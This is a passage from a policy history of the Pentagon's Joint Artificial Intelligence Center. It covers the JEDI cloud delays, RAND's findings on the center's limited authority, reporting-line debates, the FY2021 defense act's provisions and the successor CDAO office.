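Besides money, the center was waiting for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single commercial cloud for the whole department. The center was supposed to be one of its first users, according to HSToday. Training AI takes a lot of data and computing power, which a shared cloud can supply more cheaply than many separate networks. A shared cloud also makes updates easier, and General Shanahan wanted to update algorithms around the world in minutes instead of spending months carrying disks from place to place.

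Esper put the JEDI contract under review in the summer of 2019, and the department awarded it to Microsoft that October, so his review accounts for a few months of delay at most. The legal fight over whether Amazon should have won then caused a longer delay. Edwards (2020) reported in *Pentagon Eyes JEDI Cloud Contract Award Re-announcement by End of August* that the department was still evaluating the companies' responses at the end of July 2020.

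The JEDI delay held the center back, according to its director, General Shanahan. "It slowed us down, no question about it," he said in May 2020, in Breaking Defense's *Joint AI Center Turns To Air Force cloudONE As JEDI Stalls*. He did not say by how much. Defense One's *JEDI delay slows DOD's AI push* (2020) quotes him adding that "the gears are in motion."

The center borrowed an Air Force cloud that Maven had used and built Project Salus on it. Salus, the forecasting tool for pandemic supplies that Esper later praised, drew on 70 sources of data, and the team had a basic working version in 29 days. But the center was due to lose access to that cloud in the fall, so it had to prepare to move to another Air Force system, cloudONE, and expected to move again when JEDI was ready, with each move taking engineers away from building anything new.

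The center also went ahead with the Joint Common Foundation, the shared platform that Esper would describe in September. It hired the consulting firm Deloitte in August 2020 under an $80 million contract and had already moved its main initiatives onto the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Military Cloud for Creating Artificial Intelligence Takes Shape*. The JAIC said it would build the platform on another approved cloud and make it "JEDI ready". Munoz (2020) reported that some users inside the department had early access by 10 September, though the platform was still a prototype.

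The wait may have hurt combat projects most. The center aimed to have the platform fully working within a year, but only for unclassified data, and it did not plan to start testing on the military's secret network until fiscal 2021. Software that helps commanders find and track targets probably could not go without that network for as long as helicopter maintenance could. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, before the center could move onto it.

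## Whether the center had enough authority

Funding paid for the JAIC's engineers and computing time, but it did not give the center the power to make a military service share its data or give up a project that duplicated another's. In December 2019, Tarraf and colleagues concluded in a RAND study that the department had not given the center the "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments" its job required. Esper had said much the same a month earlier, when he called for the department to "empower the JAIC".

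### What RAND found

The RAND team prepared six historical case studies and interviewed 102 people: 59 in the Defense Department, nine in other federal agencies, 25 in industry and nine in universities. The government interviews ran from 3 April to 29 August 2019. About three-quarters of that period came before Esper took office, so the study mostly describes the center he inherited.

RAND's central finding was that the center's powers did not match its duties. Under the memo that created the JAIC, the director had to keep an account of the department's AI projects, and other offices had to coordinate the largest ones with the center. Beyond that, they were "highly encouraged" to collaborate. Pentagon officials told RAND that the director could not direct AI spending or stop a project that went against the department's strategy. He could make a list of projects, but Tarraf and colleagues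 doubted that a list would do much to spread AI.

The services' plans for AI were already diverging. The Army's AI strategy dealt mainly with combat systems, while the Air Force's concentrated on data and computing infrastructure. The JAIC could point this out but had no way to make either service change its plans.

Many of the people RAND interviewed were also unsure what the center was for. Some wanted a library of good practice. Others wanted a specialist office for jobs such as setting testing standards, or an agency answering directly to the Secretary or his deputy. RAND suspected that the department had not decided. This weakens the case for simply adding power, since it is hard to say how much authority an office needs before settling what it should do. The center also had no five-year plan with measurable goals, and new legal powers would not have given it one.

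General Shanahan had commissioned the study, so its recommendation to strengthen his office deserves some suspicion. Breaking Defense called RAND's work independent and thorough but warned that it rarely challenges the premises of the Pentagon's questions. That description fits this study. Tarraf and colleagues assumed that the JAIC would remain the focal point for military AI for several years and would have to perform all its assigned roles. Given those assumptions, the center was almost bound to need more power.

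Much of RAND's evidence for centralization came from companies, including one whose representative credited its success to centralizing early. A chief executive can give orders to every division, whereas the JAIC's director was two levels below the Secretary and commanded none of the services. RAND acknowledged that the department might be closer to a conglomerate than to an ordinary large company. Still, the finding about the director's powers does not depend on this comparison or on who paid for the study.

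RAND also advised the center to start with administrative uses of AI, such as managing finances or health records. A later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), estimated that the department could deploy these widely within five years, while most AI in weapon systems would take more than ten. The JAIC instead made combat its main effort in 2020. That probably increased its need for the services' cooperation, because they owned the weapons, command systems and much of the data.

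### Two remedies

RAND's first option was to give the JAIC legal power over the services' AI budgets and staff. The second was to form a council of AI leaders from each service, which the JAIC's director would chair but not control. Each service would also create or strengthen its own central AI office. Under either option, the director would appear at least once a year before the Deputy's Management Action Group, where senior leaders settle disputes over money and priorities.

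Suppose the Army and the Air Force are each paying for software that finds vehicles in drone video. Under the existing rules, the JAIC could point out the overlap and offer advice. With budget power, its director could block one project or require both services to use the same tool. With a council, the director would first raise the matter with the two services' AI leaders. If they could not agree, the director could take it to the deputy secretary, who could order the services to act.

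RAND's first option would be faster, and it would match the center's powers to its task of spreading AI across the whole department. But it would probably need an act of Congress. It would also partly reverse a reorganization that took effect in February 2018, in which Congress broke up the Pentagon's central acquisition office and returned much of the power over purchasing to the services. And the center had 75 authorized positions for fiscal 2020, which seems far too few to judge AI spending across the armed forces.

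The JAIC's own superior, Dana Deasy, already had a central veto over spending. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2019 (*Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Dana Deasy*), he said that he certified information technology budgets across the department and that refusing to certify a budget was among his most effective tools. A similar check on AI spending would have been a smaller step than full control of the services' AI budgets and staff, but to use it, the department would have had to agree on what counted as AI spending.

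The council fitted the existing system better, and RAND said the department could set it up without Congress. Its weakness was that the services' own AI offices had little power. One of the leaders of the Air Force's AI team, for example, was a captain, a fairly junior officer who could hardly commit the service's money. RAND therefore wanted to strengthen those offices as well as bring their leaders together.

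RAND also described a more modest role for the JAIC, which would set policy and standards and collect good practice. The department might then make useful but slower progress. This is the strongest alternative to giving the center more power, because it would bring its job closer to the powers it already had. Tarraf and colleagues thought such central work was probably necessary but unlikely to be enough for rapid change.

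Deasy called the study a "thorough and thoughtful critique", according to Breaking Defense. He said the department would consider it alongside advice from the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI, but did not endorse either option. His answers to the senators two months earlier suggest he was comfortable with divided responsibility. He wrote that the Pentagon seldom put one organization in charge of a technology from research to maintenance. The services were responsible for fitting AI into their own weapons and training their own people.

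### Norquist's designation

By the time RAND published, David Norquist, Esper's deputy, had taken the smaller step of designating the JAIC's director as the senior official for coordinating AI. *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), a memo from the National Security Commission on AI, dates the designation to 2 October 2019. The fiscal 2019 defense act required the department to name such an official, so the designation was partly a matter of complying with the law.

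The role covered setting AI policy, speeding up development, and getting finished systems into use. Deasy said in his answers that the department was still working out whether its existing division of responsibilities suited the new mandate. Breaking Defense reported that the director would work with the technical director for AI in the Pentagon's research office, and that the two offices had to produce an implementation plan by 2 April 2020. The director could give the services guidance but could not give them orders or control their AI spending.

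Esper called for empowering the center nearly five weeks after this designation, so he presumably did not think the designation had given it enough authority. It did give the JAIC a stronger basis for bringing other offices together. The center and the CIO set up a steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees, according to GAO. By March 2020 the steering group had approved a common definition of AI for the department, a first step toward counting its AI projects.

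That June, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended further work, including a reliable way to account for AI projects and better ways to share data. A central office could write rules for both, but it would still depend on the services to report their projects and open their databases.

### Whom the director should answer to

In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the JAIC's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate that oversight to his deputy. The commission cited Esper's statements about AI and argued that the change would reinforce what he had called his top technology priority. One of its 15 members, McFarland, had interviewed Esper in November.

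Under the existing arrangement, the director worked for Deasy, who was also responsible for the department's networks, cybersecurity and cloud computing. A direct line to the deputy secretary would let the director take a dispute with a service straight to someone with the power to settle it. The services might also cooperate sooner if they expected the deputy secretary to back the director. The director would not personally gain any power to command them, though, and a busy or uninterested deputy could leave the center no better off.

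The commission cited as a precedent the Strategic Capabilities Office, another small Pentagon body that tried to put new technology to military use. It believed that reporting directly to the deputy secretary had helped that office win support and resources. The office later lost that direct reporting line in a reorganization, and Congress restored it in the fiscal 2020 defense act. The example supports direct access, but it also shows that a reorganization can take that access away.

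The commission wanted the JAIC to remain in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and still receive its money through the Defense Information Systems Agency. The center would lead work on AI applications, while the CIO concentrated on the department's wider digital systems. The commission also urged the department, which had been considering a civilian, to keep a three-star officer in charge. Groen's nomination that September was consistent with this advice.

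Esper could change the reporting line without waiting for Congress. The commission urged him to issue a memo immediately and asked Congress to put the change into law. On 17 September, eight days after Esper praised the center at its symposium, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) were still requesting the change in their *Joint Written Testimony*. They again quoted Esper's view of AI's importance and supported a provision in the House defense bill.

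The director still reported to the CIO in early December 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). By then Trump had dismissed Esper. Esper may have preferred to let Congress decide, since a law would last longer than a memo. But a memo could have taken effect while the bill was still moving, and would have been an easy way to act on what he had said in November 2019.

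### What Congress changed

The fiscal 2021 defense act became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode Trump's veto. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (U.S. Congress, 2021) gave the JAIC several things its supporters wanted. A separate provision, Section 808, dealt with contracts.

| Subject | What the act provided | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The director reports to the deputy secretary, with nobody in between | Two years, unless the deputy decides to continue it |
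| Data | The Secretary must issue regulations giving the director access to the services' data and AI models | Regulations due within 180 days |
| Contracts | The director gets the purchasing powers of an agency head for the center's work | A $75 million cap on new contracts |
| Outside advice | A board of experts meets at least every three months | Advice only |
| Military staff | The center reports on the jobs that service members get after leaving it | No control over those jobs |
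| Emerging technology | The Secretary may create a senior steering committee | Optional, and the JAIC's director is not a named member |

The data provision may have been the most useful for dealing with the services. Tarraf and colleagues had found that poor or unavailable data was a main obstacle for both Project Maven and the JAIC's maintenance work. Some staff withheld data because it gave them influence or protected them from scrutiny, while others feared a security breach. The act required regulations that would let the director find, use and share the services' data. Even with access, the director could still find that records had not been kept or that databases had not been documented. The act also removed the words "to the degree practicable" from the introduction to the senior official's list of duties, which made those duties harder to put off.

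The GSA had handled the center's order with Booz Allen, so the JAIC had to work through another agency's purchasing staff. The new contracting power would let the director make some contracts under the center's own authority. Section 808 also required a demonstration that the center was ready and a plan for overseeing its purchases, according to the summary in U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. The power could help the center deliver useful software sooner, but it gave the director no control over what the Army or Navy bought.

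Accounts of the $75 million cap disagree. GAO describes it as a total for fiscal 2021 through 2025, while Inside Defense reported $75 million a year. The cap would average $15 million a year under GAO's account, or about 5 percent of the center's fiscal 2021 budget, compared with about 27 percent under Inside Defense's. Either way, the center would need other agencies to handle much of its contracting if it wanted to spend most of its budget on contracts.

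The reporting requirement on military staff concerned a weakness in the center's authority. The center borrowed officers from the services, which controlled their next jobs and promotions. If working at the JAIC hurt an officer's career, good officers would have reason to avoid it. Congress asked for evidence of any such harm but did not give the center a say in promotions.

The act's AI subtitle did not give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets or staff, as RAND's first option would have done. It came closer to the second option by relying on the deputy secretary to settle disputes. It also required the Secretary to give AI responsibilities to officials in each military department, which kept the work divided. Congress raised the center's standing but did not reverse its earlier decision to return purchasing authority to the services.

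### The successor office

The department moved the director under the deputy secretary in response to the act, but this did not settle who was responsible for what. In March 2022, more than a year after the act became law, GAO reported that officials were still writing the guidance and agreements that would define each organization's role in AI work. GAO recommended that the department finish them, and the department agreed.

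By then the JAIC had shifted from building its own AI toward offering others technical services, advice and help with purchasing. Like the shared cloud platform, such help could win the center influence without formal power, but it works less well when a military service would have to give up money or control to cooperate. The JAIC never had the budget power RAND proposed, so its record cannot show whether that power would have produced better results or just more resistance.

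In December 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which began work in February 2022. It succeeded the JAIC and put AI, data and digital services under one senior official, which made sense because data problems had often held up AI projects. The new office still reported directly to the deputy secretary, but combining several central offices did not by itself give their chief command over the military services.

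The AI office lost its direct line to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Congress had guaranteed the JAIC that direct line for two years, until January 2023, and left any extension to the deputy secretary. The 2025 change again put a superior between the AI chief and the deputy. In a dispute with a service, the office would now depend partly on the under secretary's willingness to take its side.
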